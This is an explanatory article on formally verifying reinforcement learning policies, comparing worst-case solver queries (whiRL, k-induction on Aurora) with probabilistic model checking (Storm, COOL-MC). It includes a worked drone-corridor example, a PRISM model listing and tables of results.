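# Worst-case and probabilistic models of the environment in the verification of reinforcement learning policies

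## What is uncertain in a policy's environment, and how can a model express it?

Reinforcement learning trains software to make sequences of decisions. A learning program acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts itself to increase its total reward. Training produces a *policy*, a function that maps the observed state of the environment to an action. Today this function is usually a neural network. Verifying a policy means showing by mathematical analysis, and not just by trial runs, that it behaves acceptably. The analysis requires a model of both the policy and its environment, and the environment model must account for things nobody can predict, such as noise, faults, disturbances and the behaviour of other agents. There are two main ways to do this. With a worst-case model, the analysis assumes the worst possible outcome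 wherever there is uncertainty and checks whether anything can go wrong. A probabilistic model assigns probabilities to the outcomes, and the analysis determines how likely failure is.

### The policy and its loop

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as a drone's position and speed, and an action is something the policy can choose to do in response. Each action changes the environment, and the policy then observes the new state and picks the next action, for as long as the system runs. Together, the policy and environment form a *closed loop*. Much of the research concerns deterministic, memoryless policies. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) defines these as policies that select exactly one action based on the current state alone. With such a policy, anything unpredictable in the closed loop comes from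 outside the policy.

Checking the network by itself is easier, and for some purposes it is enough. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of checking whether a policy can choose "forward" when a robot has an obstacle directly ahead and its distance readings are off by some bounded amount. This check requires no model of the environment. But a policy that withstands small input errors at every step may still eventually cause a collision, because errors build up over a long run and the policy's own actions determine which states it meets next.

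Requirements on a closed loop come in two kinds, named safety and liveness properties in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977). A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) gives an example of each for Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. The safety property is that Aurora never advises a lower rate when it observes excellent network conditions, meaning no lost packets and almost no delay. The liveness property is that if those conditions persist, Aurora always eventually raises the rate.

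A finite run can refute a safety property, since nothing that happens later can undo a crash, but it cannot refute a liveness property, because the good event may still come. If the requirement has a *horizon*, a number of steps over which it is checked, a finite run can refute either kind. For example, a system that must reach its goal within 20 steps has failed if it has not done so by step 20. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives both kinds of requirement a horizon, so that systems must reach a goal set within it and stay out of the unsafe states at every step up to it.

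### Sources of uncertainty

Uncertainty can enter the loop at several points.

- Sensor noise: a robot perceives obstacles through an imprecise sensor. If it treats every reading as correct, it may at some point make a disastrous decision, as Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, observe.
- Actuator faults: the policy orders an action and the hardware does something else. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider actions that fail to execute and actions that "stick", so that the controller carries them out twice in one step.
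- Physical disturbances: a gust of wind pushes an aircraft sideways.
- Other agents: the driver of the car in front brakes abruptly.
- Unknown initial states: in a pendulum benchmark from *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), the starting angle may lie anywhere between 1.0 and 1.2 and the starting angular velocity anywhere between 0 and 0.2. From step 10 to step 20 the angle must stay between 0 and 1.
- Ignorance of the dynamics: engineers know the mass of a self-driving car only to within a range, say 950 to 1,050 kg in an example of Badings and colleagues, and so they do not know exactly how it will respond to the engine.

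The source of an uncertainty does not settle how to model it. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for training policies that tolerate disturbances, has a random mode for every source of disturbance it covers, and for observations and actions it has an adversarial mode too. (It also disturbs rewards. Those matter during training, but verification of a finished policy has no use for them.)

### Randomness and ignorance

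The reason an outcome is uncertain matters more for the model. Badings and colleagues separate *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness in the process itself, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. If a car accelerates twice with the same force, it will reach slightly different speeds because of effects too complicated to specify exactly. Over many trials those speeds have a distribution, and no realistic amount of further study would remove the variation, although what counts as "realistic" may be a philosophical question. Uncertainty about the car's mass is epistemic, because the mass has a single value and better scales would narrow the range of possible values. Until someone weighs the car, there is no evidence that 960 kg is more likely than 1,040 kg.

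Badings and colleagues see no logical justification for a probabilistic model of a quantity of this second sort unless likelihoods for its different values are available. A committed Bayesian would still put a distribution on the mass. This is coherent, but the resulting chance of failure then partly reflects the modeller's assumptions.

In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty mix. A sensor's error is random, but its users may not know the error's typical size, which they could learn by taking more measurements. Transition probabilities in general may also be unknown. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) write in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that assuming precisely known probabilities is often prohibitive in practice, and that in reinforcement learning one can only estimate them from data.

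On some views, other parts of the environment should not be given probabilities at all. Lecture slides from the developers of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, mention the order in which parallel components take their turns, the unknown adversary of a security protocol, and details that a specification leaves open. However, *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) counts the presence of humans among the reasons for using probabilities, along with noisy sensors, unreliable communication and faulty hardware. Pedestrians and attackers are both other agents, but someone with records of how pedestrians cross a road has grounds for a distribution that are usually missing for a deliberate attacker.

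### Possibilities and probabilities

The simplest way to express an uncertain outcome is as a set of possibilities. This set is usually defined by a *transition relation* T(x, x'), a predicate that is true whenever state x' may follow state x. Amir and colleagues define T(x, x') as true if, after the network receives x and selects an action, the environment can respond in a way that leads to x'. T therefore already accounts for the policy's decision. A state may have many successors, and T does not assign them probabilities.

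Computer scientists call an open choice of this kind *nondeterministic*. The programs in Lamport's paper could already contain an assignment that might produce any of several permitted values. A proof about such a model has to cover every successor, however implausible, so this is the *worst-case treatment* of uncertainty. In practice, a solver searches for a run that follows T and ends in a bad state.

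For physical systems, whose states are real numbers, T often takes the form of an equation with a free term. Akinwande and colleagues write the next state as

x' = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here F describes how the system moves without control, u(x) is the output of the network, B converts that output into an effect on the state, and δ is the length of a time step. The disturbance ε may take any value in a fixed set E, so a larger E allows stronger disturbances. In the pendulum benchmark, E contains only zero, so there is no disturbance and only the starting state is uncertain.

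The *probabilistic treatment* replaces the set with a distribution P(x' | x, a), which gives the probability that the next state is x' when the current state is x and the action is a. For each x and a, these probabilities sum to 1 over x'. The outcomes with positive probability form the *support* of the distribution. In Bacci and Parker's example of a faulty actuator, if action a normally leads from x to a different state y but fails to execute with probability p, then P(y | x, a) = 1 − p and P(x | x, a) = p. The support is {x, y} if 0 < p < 1.

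A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, combines open choices with probabilities. It has a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and, for each action a available in a state x, a distribution P(x' | x, a) over the next state x'. The states usually carry labels such as "crash" or "goal". Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate it with a robot on a grid of six cells. In one cell the robot may go east or southeast. If it goes east, it arrives with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, uses a children's board game. The die falls at random, but a player who rolls the basket may pick any fruit still on the trees.

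A policy π fixes the action in every state, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain called the *induced Markov chain* of the policy. The next state in this chain follows the distribution P(x' | x, π(x)). Because no choices remain open, the chain has a single probability of ever reaching a crash, which a probabilistic model checker can compute.

The open choices in an MDP can represent the policy's decisions, an opponent's moves, or the modeller's ignorance. Bacci and Parker use them to represent ignorance when they build an *abstraction*, a simpler model that includes at least all the behaviours of the original. Their controllers have real-valued states, hence infinitely many possible starting points, which they group into finitely many boxes. For every state inside a box, the true next state must lie inside the box to which the abstract model leads. The policy may choose different actions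 in different parts of one box, and the abstraction leaves open which part the system is in. The highest failure probability over all these choices is therefore a sound upper bound on the true probability, but the bound may be much too high because the abstraction can also contain behaviours that the real system lacks.

Aviation rules use both worst-case and probabilistic models for the same disturbance, turbulent air. They concern the strength of an airframe rather than a learned policy, but the modelling problem is the same. The US regulation *Gust and turbulence loads* (eCFR) requires a worst-case search over single gusts, in which manufacturers try enough gusts, with build-up distances between 30 and 350 feet, to find the critical response for each load on the structure. It separately requires an analysis of continuous turbulence, which the FAA's guidance, *Dynamic Gust Loads* (2014),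 models as random, with a Gaussian distribution of gust intensities. The worst-case search also depends on statistics, because the limit on gust severity is based on how often such gusts occur. According to the FAA, the design gust speeds derive from gusts that occur once in 70,000 flight hours.

### A drone in a corridor

The following example also involves gusts and is small enough to work through by hand. A drone flies along a corridor. Its lateral position x is an integer, with 0 on the centre line, and the flight ends in a crash if the absolute value of x reaches 4. The drone starts at x = 0. At each step, the policy moves it one unit toward 0, or leaves it in place if it is already there. A gust then shifts it by +2 or −2, each with probability 0.05, or not at all with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps.

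| Position x | After the policy's move | Next position, gust of −2 (0.05) | Next position, no gust (0.9) | Next position, gust of +2 (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 (crash) |

Negative positions mirror these. Only the gust is uncertain. The drone measures its position exactly, its motors carry out every command, and it is alone in the corridor.

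Both models follow from the table. In the worst-case model, T(2, x') is true for x' = −1, 1 and 3 and false for all other positions. In the probabilistic model, the drone is an MDP with three actions (one unit left, one unit right, stay). The policy fixes one action in each state, which induces a Markov chain on the nine positions from −4 to 4. From position 2, the chain moves to −1, 1 and 3 with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, and these three positions are the support of this distribution.

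We assume here that the gusts are independent. In an MDP, the next state may depend only on the current state and action. If gusts tended to come in series, the state would have to include the wind as well as x.

The safety property requires that the drone never reach 4 or −4. For a horizon of k steps, there are two questions. The first is whether the drone can crash, that is, whether some sequence of at most k transitions, each permitted by T, leads from 0 to 4 or −4. The answer is yes or no, and a yes comes with a series of gusts that causes the crash. The second is the probability of a crash within k steps, given the probabilities of the gusts.

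## What does a worst-case solver query prove?

A solver does not need gust probabilities to determine whether the drone can crash within k steps. It takes the policy, the transition relation and the negation of the safety property as one set of constraints and searches for values that satisfy all of them. Any such values describe a crash. If the solver proves that there are none, the drone cannot crash within k steps in the model.

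### From one decision to a whole run

The simplest query concerns a single decision. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) defines it by a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. Q usually expresses the opposite of the desired behaviour. The solver looks for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. If one exists, the answer is SAT ("satisfiable") and x is a counterexample. If none exists, the answer is UNSAT.

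To do this, the solver needs the network in the form of constraints. Most of the work in this area uses ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output y = max(0, z). The sum is linear, and the maximum is a choice between two linear cases. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, translate this choice into mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a format in which all constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that z always lies between l and u, and let δ be a variable that can only be 0 or 1. Then four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

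y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·δ,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

The constraints force y = z and z ≥ 0 when δ = 1, and y = 0 and z ≤ 0 when δ = 0. A network of n neurons has n of these binary variables and up to 2ⁿ ways to set them, which is the main reason the queries are slow to solve. SMT solvers such as Marabou work through the same cases by combining logic and arithmetic.

In a closed loop the policy acts again and again, so one copy of the network is not enough. Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool called whiRL that lines up k copies, one for each state of a run. Its user supplies a predicate I(x) for the states in which a run may start, the transition relation T(x, x'), and a predicate B(x) for the bad states. The query is then:

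there exist x₁, …, xₖ such that I(x₁), and T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) for every i from 1 to k − 1, and B(xᵢ) for at least one i

This is *bounded model checking*. All copies have the same weights, but each has its own input. The first copy computes the action in x₁, T restricts x₂ to states that can follow this action, the second copy computes the action in x₂, and so on. The last state needs a copy too, because B may refer to the action as well as the situation ("heavy packet loss, and the policy does not slow down"). A run of k states has k − 1 steps, so a horizon of three steps takes four states.

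### Where the uncertainty enters

Wind and noise are represented inside T. Wherever the policy's action does not fully determine the environment's response, T contains a bounded free variable, and the unrolled formula contains a fresh copy of that variable for every step. In the equation of Akinwande and colleagues, for instance, the disturbance ε becomes ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each of which may take any value in the set E regardless of the others. Akintunde and colleagues give the environment a finite number of possible responses at each step. Their encoding has one 0-or-1 variable for each response and requires these variables to add up to 1, so the solver must select exactly one response.

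The solver assigns values to all the variables together, so it can choose the first gust to suit the third, like an opponent who has a copy of the policy and plans the entire run in advance. Against a deterministic policy, such an opponent is no more powerful than one who decides gust by gust, because anyone who has the policy can work out its reactions beforehand. Planning in advance would make a difference if the policy chose its actions at random. Eliyahu and colleagues restrict whiRL to deterministic policies, and for two of their three case studies they had to make a deterministic version of a policy that originally chose at random.

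A new variable at each step suits gusts, which can differ from one step to the next. For an unknown constant, such as the mass of a car, the query should use one variable that all steps share. Otherwise the solver could assign the car a low mass when it brakes and a high mass when it accelerates.

### The drone's query

On whole-number positions, two ReLU neurons are enough to compute where the drone's policy moves it:

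p(x) = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, −x − 1)

For example, p(2) = 1, p(−3) = −2 and p(0) = 0. The transition relation is x' = p(x) + g, where the gust g is −2, 0 or 2. The only initial state is 0, and a state is bad if its absolute value is at least 4.

For a horizon of one step, the constraints give x₂ = g₁, so the drone gets no further than 2 from the centre, and the query is UNSAT. For two steps, two gusts of +2 take the drone as far as it can go. The first takes it to 2, the policy moves it back to 1, and the second takes it to 3, so the query is still UNSAT. For three steps, there are only two solutions. One is g₁ = g₂ = g₃ = 2, with the positions 0, 2, 3, 4, and the other is its mirror image, with three gusts of −2.

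This calculation does not use the probabilities 0.05 and 0.9, so the answers would be the same if a gust came once in a million steps. They are, however, very sensitive to the size of the gusts. If positions and gusts are real numbers and gusts are limited to 1.9 in either direction, the worst run is 0, 1.9, 2.8, 3.7, and a crash requires a fourth gust. Reducing the bound by 5% therefore changes the answer at a horizon of three steps from SAT to UNSAT, even though the policy is the same.

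### What each answer means

An UNSAT answer covers every run of the model up to the horizon, from every initial state that satisfies I and with every sequence of outcomes within the bounds. For the drone at two steps, there are nine gust sequences, which could also be checked by simulation. With real-valued gusts there are infinitely many, and simulation could only sample them. The proof holds for any distribution of gusts within the bounds, even if gusts come in series, but it does not cover stronger gusts or longer flights.

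T also has to include everything the real environment can do. Where an exact T is too complicated, Eliyahu and colleagues deliberately use one that allows more behaviour than the real environment does. UNSAT answers remain valid, but the solver may return counterexamples that could not occur in reality. A smaller reservation is that the toolkit of Akintunde and colleagues represents real numbers in double-precision floating point, so its proofs are not quite proofs in exact arithmetic.

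A SAT answer gives one run. An engineer can replay it, add it to the training data or write a rule that overrides the policy in that situation. But the answer doesn't show how likely the run is, and it may be rare or typical. For example, whiRL found states in which DeepRM, a policy that assigns computing jobs to a cluster, tried to schedule a job instead of waiting even though the cluster had no free resources. Nothing in these SAT answers indicated that the behaviour was typical. Amir and colleagues later showed that it was, using the successor tool, whiRL 2.0. They proved that whenever the queue is full of identical jobs, DeepRM ranks scheduling the second job above waiting, however busy the cluster is.

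### Liveness and unbounded runs

A liveness property needs a different query. A finite run can refute it only by returning to an earlier state, since the system may then repeat the same loop forever. whiRL therefore searches for x₁, …, xₖ in which no state is good and xₖ equals an earlier state. Suppose the drone starts at 2 and must eventually return to the centre line. A calm step takes it to 1, and a gust of +2 takes it back to 2, completing a loop. A gust in exactly every second step forever has probability zero under the corridor's distribution. A *fairness* assumption is a condition that excludes such runs. whiRL's search misses infinite runs that never repeat a state, as Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge.

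Some systems cannot repeat a state. Pensieve, a policy that picks the resolution of streamed video, takes the number of remaining video segments as an input, and this number falls with every step. For such systems, whiRL provides *bounded liveness*. The user chooses a position l in the run, and the solver looks for a run in which none of the states from xₗ to xₖ is good. The counterexample doesn't need a loop, because the property requires a good state by a deadline rather than eventually.

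Eliyahu and colleagues checked two properties of Pensieve in this way, for k from 2 to 8. The first was that in good network conditions Pensieve should at some point choose a resolution above the lowest. At every k, whiRL found a violation, with short videos that Pensieve streamed almost entirely at the lowest resolution. The second was that in poor conditions Pensieve should at some point stop choosing high resolutions, and whiRL found no violation. Running times rose from a few seconds at k = 2 to about an hour at k = 8.

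Each of these UNSAT answers holds only for its own k. whiRL 2.0 removes this bound with *k-induction*. For a liveness property, it drops the initial condition I from the query and looks for k successive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good. If this is UNSAT, no run can go k states without a good one, so the property holds for infinite runs. For a safety property, the solver looks for a sequence of acceptable states that ends in a bad one, also starting anywhere. If no such sequence of a certain length exists, a run can only fail in its first few steps, which an ordinary bounded query checks.

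Such a proof works only if the gusts are weaker. Suppose they shift the drone by at most 1. From position 3 the policy moves it to 2, and a gust can bring it back to 3 but not to 4. The other positions are further from the walls. No single step leads from inside the corridor to a crash, so the drone never crashes, however long it flies.

A SAT answer to an induction query is often inconclusive, because the run may start in a state that the system never reaches. whiRL 2.0 therefore alternates between bounded and induction queries. It stops if the bounded query finds a real violation or the induction query proves the property. Otherwise, it raises k by one and tries again until time runs out.

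### Aurora

The best-documented use of these queries is on Aurora, the network that controls a computer's sending rate. The version that Eliyahu and colleagues verified has 48 hidden neurons and takes 30 inputs, which are three statistics for each of the ten most recent decisions. The *latency gradient* indicates whether delays are growing, the *latency ratio* compares the current delay with the smallest one so far, and the *sending ratio* compares the packets sent with the packets that arrive. The original Aurora used an activation function that Marabou could not handle, so the researchers replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network, which then earned rewards similar to the original's.

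In the model used to verify Aurora, any state may be an initial state. At each step, the ten-entry history must shift by one place, with the rate Aurora has just chosen recorded in the newest entry. The query contains no model of the internet, so the solver is otherwise free to choose how the network responds, within ranges that are part of each property. "Excellent conditions" means that all ten latency gradients lie between −0.01 and 0.01, all latency ratios lie between 1.00 and 1.01, and all sending ratios equal 1. "Heavy loss" has the same latency ranges, but every sending ratio is at least 2, so at most half the packets arrive.

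| Property | Conditions | What Aurora should do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (liveness) | Excellent | Eventually change its rate | No violation for k up to 10 |
| 2 (liveness) | Excellent | Eventually raise its rate | Violation at k = 2 |
| 3 (safety) | Heavy loss | Lower its rate at once | Violation at k = 1 |
| 4 (liveness) | Heavy loss | Eventually lower its rate | No violation for k up to 8, timeout at 9 and 10 |

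In the counterexample to property 2, Aurora keeps lowering its rate on a perfect connection until it reaches the minimum, and stays there. In the counterexample to property 3, it holds its rate steady under high and fluctuating packet loss. Eliyahu and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such failures, because the results depend on the network's training time and data, and because some of the systems they studied already have rules to override bad decisions.

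Properties 1 to 3 took seconds. Property 4 took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for k from 4 to 6, and hours for 7 and 8. From k = 9 on, the solver hit the 24-hour limit. These runs used a single processor thread in 2021, so how steeply the times grow is more informative than the times. At k = 9, the number of neurons rises from 48 to 432, and the number of switch settings rises, in the worst case, from 2⁴⁸ to 2⁴³².

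Amir and colleagues used induction with k = 5 to prove, in about 4.5 hours, that Aurora always eventually lowers its rate under persistent heavy loss. The proof covers infinite runs, whereas whiRL had reached only k = 8. The induction query is more demanding because an UNSAT answer rules out every run of five states without a rate cut, not just those that form a loop. That single answer therefore also rules out all longer runs without a rate cut.

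Amir and colleagues also report proving within seconds, at k = 2, that excellent conditions always eventually lead to a higher rate. This seems to conflict with the earlier violation of property 2, where the counterexample consists of two successive states in which Aurora does not raise its rate. The induction query at k = 2 rules out any such pair, so the two results cannot both be true of the same network with the same transition relation. The 2021 papers do not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the second study used a newly trained network.

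### How much depends on the ranges

A proof about Aurora in excellent conditions does not apply to a connection with a latency ratio of 1.02. The solver cannot determine whether a real connection stays within the ranges, which is an empirical question. Eliyahu and colleagues call their choice of constants fairly ad hoc.

One remedy is to use the solver to find the constants. Amir and colleagues run a binary search, repeating the query with different bounds until they find where the result changes from SAT to UNSAT. This gave them a limit on how sharply Aurora can cut its sending rate in excellent conditions, when it should not cut it at all. They also trained several copies of Aurora to about the same average reward and searched for the levels of packet loss at which each copy failed to slow down. The copies had learned different rules despite their similar rewards. For some, failures depended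 on the proportion between the highest and lowest recent sending ratios, and for others on the absolute values.

In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) criticise whiRL and similar work for testing policies only around a few conditions that an expert picked in advance. Their tool, diffRL, also uses copies of the network, but its two copies represent the same moment. One receives x, which may be any state in a broad range, and the other receives x + s, where s is a small change. The property limits how far the two actions may differ. For instance, if a slightly larger share of packets gets through, Aurora should not switch from speeding up to slowing down.

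For Aurora, now with nine inputs and three layers of 128 neurons, they tested three properties of this kind with three solvers and a limit of 600 seconds per query. When each input could vary over 70% of its range, all three solvers proved all three properties. Over the full range, Marabou and a solver called Alpha-Beta-CROWN timed out, and the MILP solver Gurobi found violations of all three. The 70% sounds like most of the input space, but with nine inputs it is only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the volume. So the proofs covered a small part of the space, and the failures lay somewhere in the rest. (Volume is not probability, and a running system may spend nearly all its time in that 4%.)

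These queries concern single decisions. Because x ranges over all states in a region, the result holds no matter how the system reached its current state, but it does not establish where the system goes next. diffRL is thus broader than whiRL but, unlike whiRL, does not analyse sequences of steps. Analysing one decision at a time is typical of the field. In the comparison by Marzari and colleagues, all but one of the non-probabilistic methods do so.

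### How hard the problem is in general

Faster solvers will handle larger k within the 24-hour limit, but the problem is NP-complete even for one decision. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repairs a gap in the earlier proof of this and shows that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but all known methods for finding one, or for proving that none exists, can take exponential time.

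Akintunde and colleagues extended the analysis to closed loops with an uncertain environment. They proved that checking safety over a bounded number of steps is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because the question is now whether the system is safe, and a "no" answer is easy to check given a starting state and a run that ends badly. The problem is already coNP-hard for one step. In terms of complexity classes, checking several steps in an uncertain environment is therefore no harder than checking a single decision. But the formula gets longer with every step, which can increase running times, as it did for Aurora.

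Requirements that mix "on every run" with "on some run" are harder to verify. One example is the requirement that some way back to safety remains open whatever the environment does next. Akintunde and colleagues showed that verifying bounded requirements of this type is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME, a class of problems for which known algorithms can take doubly exponential time.

Akintunde and colleagues proved that, without a bound on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system always eventually reaches a given condition, even if the environment is deterministic. In their proof, two real-valued state variables store the tape of a Turing machine, and each step of the closed loop carries out one step of the machine. An algorithm that could always tell whether the loop reaches its target could also tell whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

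Because the problem is undecidable, the search over k will never end for some systems, but a tool can still settle particular cases, as whiRL 2.0 did for Aurora. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extended the approach to several policies acting together and to policies that remember earlier observations. It combines unrolling with a search for loops and with *inductive invariants*, which are sets of states that the system cannot leave once inside. Its bounded checks ran up to ten times faster than earlier methods. For unbounded properties, each of its procedures can settle some cases and must leave others open.

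## How does a probabilistic model checker verify a learned policy?

Three gusts in the same direction crash the drone, but this happens on only one in 4,000 three-step flights. A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, computes the probability of a crash from the probabilities of the individual gusts.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the same name that connects Storm to the software that trains policies. The tool takes a trained network, a model of the environment and a property, and returns a probability.

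### Describing the environment

COOL-MC expects the environment as an MDP in the PRISM language, which Storm also reads. For the corridor, the file could look like this:

```
mdp
module corridor
  x : [-4..4] init 0;
  [left]  x>-4 & x<4 -> 0.05:(x'=max(x-3,-4)) + 0.9:(x'=max(x-1,-4)) + 0.05:(x'=x+1);
  [stay]  x>-4 & x<4 -> 0.05:(x'=max(x-2,-4)) + 0.9:(x'=x) + 0.05:(x'=min(x+2,4));
  [right] x>-4 & x<4 -> 0.05:(x'=x-1) + 0.9:(x'=min(x+1,4)) + 0.05:(x'=min(x+3,4));
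  [end]   x=-4 | x=4 -> 1:(x'=x);
endmodule
label "crash" = x=-4 | x=4;
```

The state is the value of x. Each command gives the name of an action, a *guard* (the condition under which the action is available), and the possible outcomes with their probabilities. The action "left" moves the drone one unit left, and the gust then adds −2, 0 or 2, so x changes by −3, −1 or +1 in total. The terms with max and min stop the drone at the walls.

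The file does not contain the policy. All three actions are available at every position inside the corridor, so the file describes flights under any policy.

A user can train the policy on this same model or in a separate simulator. If the simulator is separate, COOL-MC does not rely on any formal relation between it and the model, and the computed probability applies only to the model. The procedure will not detect differences between the two, such as stronger gusts in the simulator than in the PRISM file.

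### Building the Markov chain

COOL-MC then builds the induced Markov chain state by state:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Run the network on this state to get its action.
3. Look up the outcomes of that action in the PRISM model, and add each one to the chain with its probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until no new states appear.

For the drone, the network chooses "stay" at position 0, which adds positions −2 and 2 to the chain. This process continues until the chain has all nine positions and 23 transitions. The full MDP has the same positions but 63 transitions, because it includes moves the policy never makes.

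The network only has to produce an action for each state, so its size and activation functions hardly matter, unlike in a solver query. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checked a policy with four layers of 512 neurons each, whereas Aurora has 48 hidden neurons.

How much the construction saves depends on the policy. The following table compares the full MDP with the chain for the sepsis model and three models from the 2022 paper. In one of these three, a taxi carries passengers and must not run out of fuel. In the other two, an agent on a grid must avoid two moving obstacles.

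| Model | MDP states | MDP transitions | Chain states | Chain transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 |
| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 112,821 | 717 | 35,045 |
| Obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 |
| Obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 |

The taxi's policy visits only 3% of the states. On the 10 × 10 grid, the policy reaches nearly all of them, and the Markov chain it induces is smaller than the full MDP mainly because it has fewer transitions. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could solve the chain. On the 12 × 12 grid, it failed on the chain too.

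In step 2, the network may choose an action whose guard is false in the current state. COOL-MC then substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, so the result applies to the network combined with this rule. If the deployed software handles such cases differently, it runs a different policy from the verified one.

### Stating the property

Users state the property in *probabilistic computation tree logic*, or PCTL. A PCTL property puts a bound on the probability that a run of the system behaves in a certain way. Gross, in the paper on weight-space programming, gives two examples for a robot:

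P≤0.01 (◇ collision)

P≥0.99 (¬collision U goal)

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", so the first property requires the probability that the robot ever collides to be at most 0.01. U means "until", so the second property requires the probability that the robot reaches its goal without colliding beforehand to be at least 0.99. A robot that never moves might satisfy the first property, but it fails the second. A bound on the operator sets a horizon, so ◇≤20 means "within 20 steps". Storm can also report the probability itself if the user writes P=? instead of a threshold.

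In that paper, a language model wrote the weights of small policy networks. One requirement, written with the until operator, was that a taxi complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while its fuel is below 4 units. One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states but met the requirement with probability 1. The language model then repaired the network using a list of optimal actions. The repaired network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. A single bad decision is enough to cause this if every run passes through it, and good decisions in states that the taxi never visits don't help.

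### Computing the probability

For a property with a horizon, the calculation works backwards from the end of the run. Let pₖ(x) be the probability of reaching a bad state within k steps when the system starts in x. If x is bad, pₖ(x) = 1 for every k. If it is not, p₀(x) = 0, and

pₖ₊₁(x) = Σ P(x' | x, π(x)) · pₖ(x'), where the sum runs over all next states x'

The system takes one step and then has k steps left, so its chance of failure is the average of the failure chances at the states it may reach next. For an until property, p(x) is 1 at the goal and 0 wherever the run has already broken the condition.

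Each round uses every transition once, so a horizon of 100 steps takes about ten times as long as a horizon of 10. The running times of the solver queries for Aurora grew far more steeply.

The corridor needs only three unknowns, because left and right are symmetrical and the policy moves the drone to 0 from both 0 and 1. Let a be the crash probability from distance 0 or 1, b from distance 2 and d from distance 3. One more step gives

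a' = 0.9a + 0.1b

b' = 0.95a + 0.05d

d' = 0.05 + 0.9b + 0.05a

In the last line, 0.05 is the chance that the next gust pushes the drone straight into the wall. All three values start at zero.

| Steps | a (from 0 or 1) | b (from 2) | d (from 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.00025 | 0.0025 | 0.05225 |
| 10 | 0.00189 | 0.00425 | 0.0537 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.074 |
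| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The drone starts at 0, so a is the probability that it crashes. This probability is zero for one and two steps, for which the solver returned UNSAT. For three steps it is 2 × 0.05³ = 0.00025, the combined probability of the only two gust sequences that cause a crash.

If the requirement is a crash probability of at most 0.01, this policy meets it for flights of up to 44 steps and violates it for longer ones. Without a horizon, the values no longer change from one step to the next, so a' = a, b' = b and d' = d. The first equation then gives a = b, the second gives b = d, and the third gives d = 1, so the drone will eventually crash with probability 1, although a similar calculation gives an average of 4,240 steps before the crash. A probability without a horizon is of little use for a system that faces the same small risk at every step.

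Storm can also solve an MDP without a policy, by taking the largest or smallest sum over all available actions in each round. This gives the highest or lowest value that any policy can achieve. The sepsis model, derived from about 17,000 patient records, has 25 actions, each a combination of doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Gross found that the probability of survival in this model is 0.8751 under the best policy and 0.633 under the worst. The trained policy reached 0.8751, so further training could not improve its survival rate in the model.

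### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods produce policies that assign a probability to each action and then draw one. The 2022 version of COOL-MC handled such a policy by always taking its most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, included the randomness itself. Their construction follows every action with a positive probability, and the chain's transition probabilities are weighted sums:

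P(x' | x) = Σ π(a | x) · P(x' | x, a), where the sum runs over all actions a

Suppose the drone's policy at position 2 moves left with probability 0.8 and stays with probability 0.2. If the drone stays, a gust of +2, which has probability 0.05, causes a crash. The chance of crashing in the next step is therefore 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, whereas the original policy cannot crash from position 2 in one step. The number of possible next positions rises from three to six.

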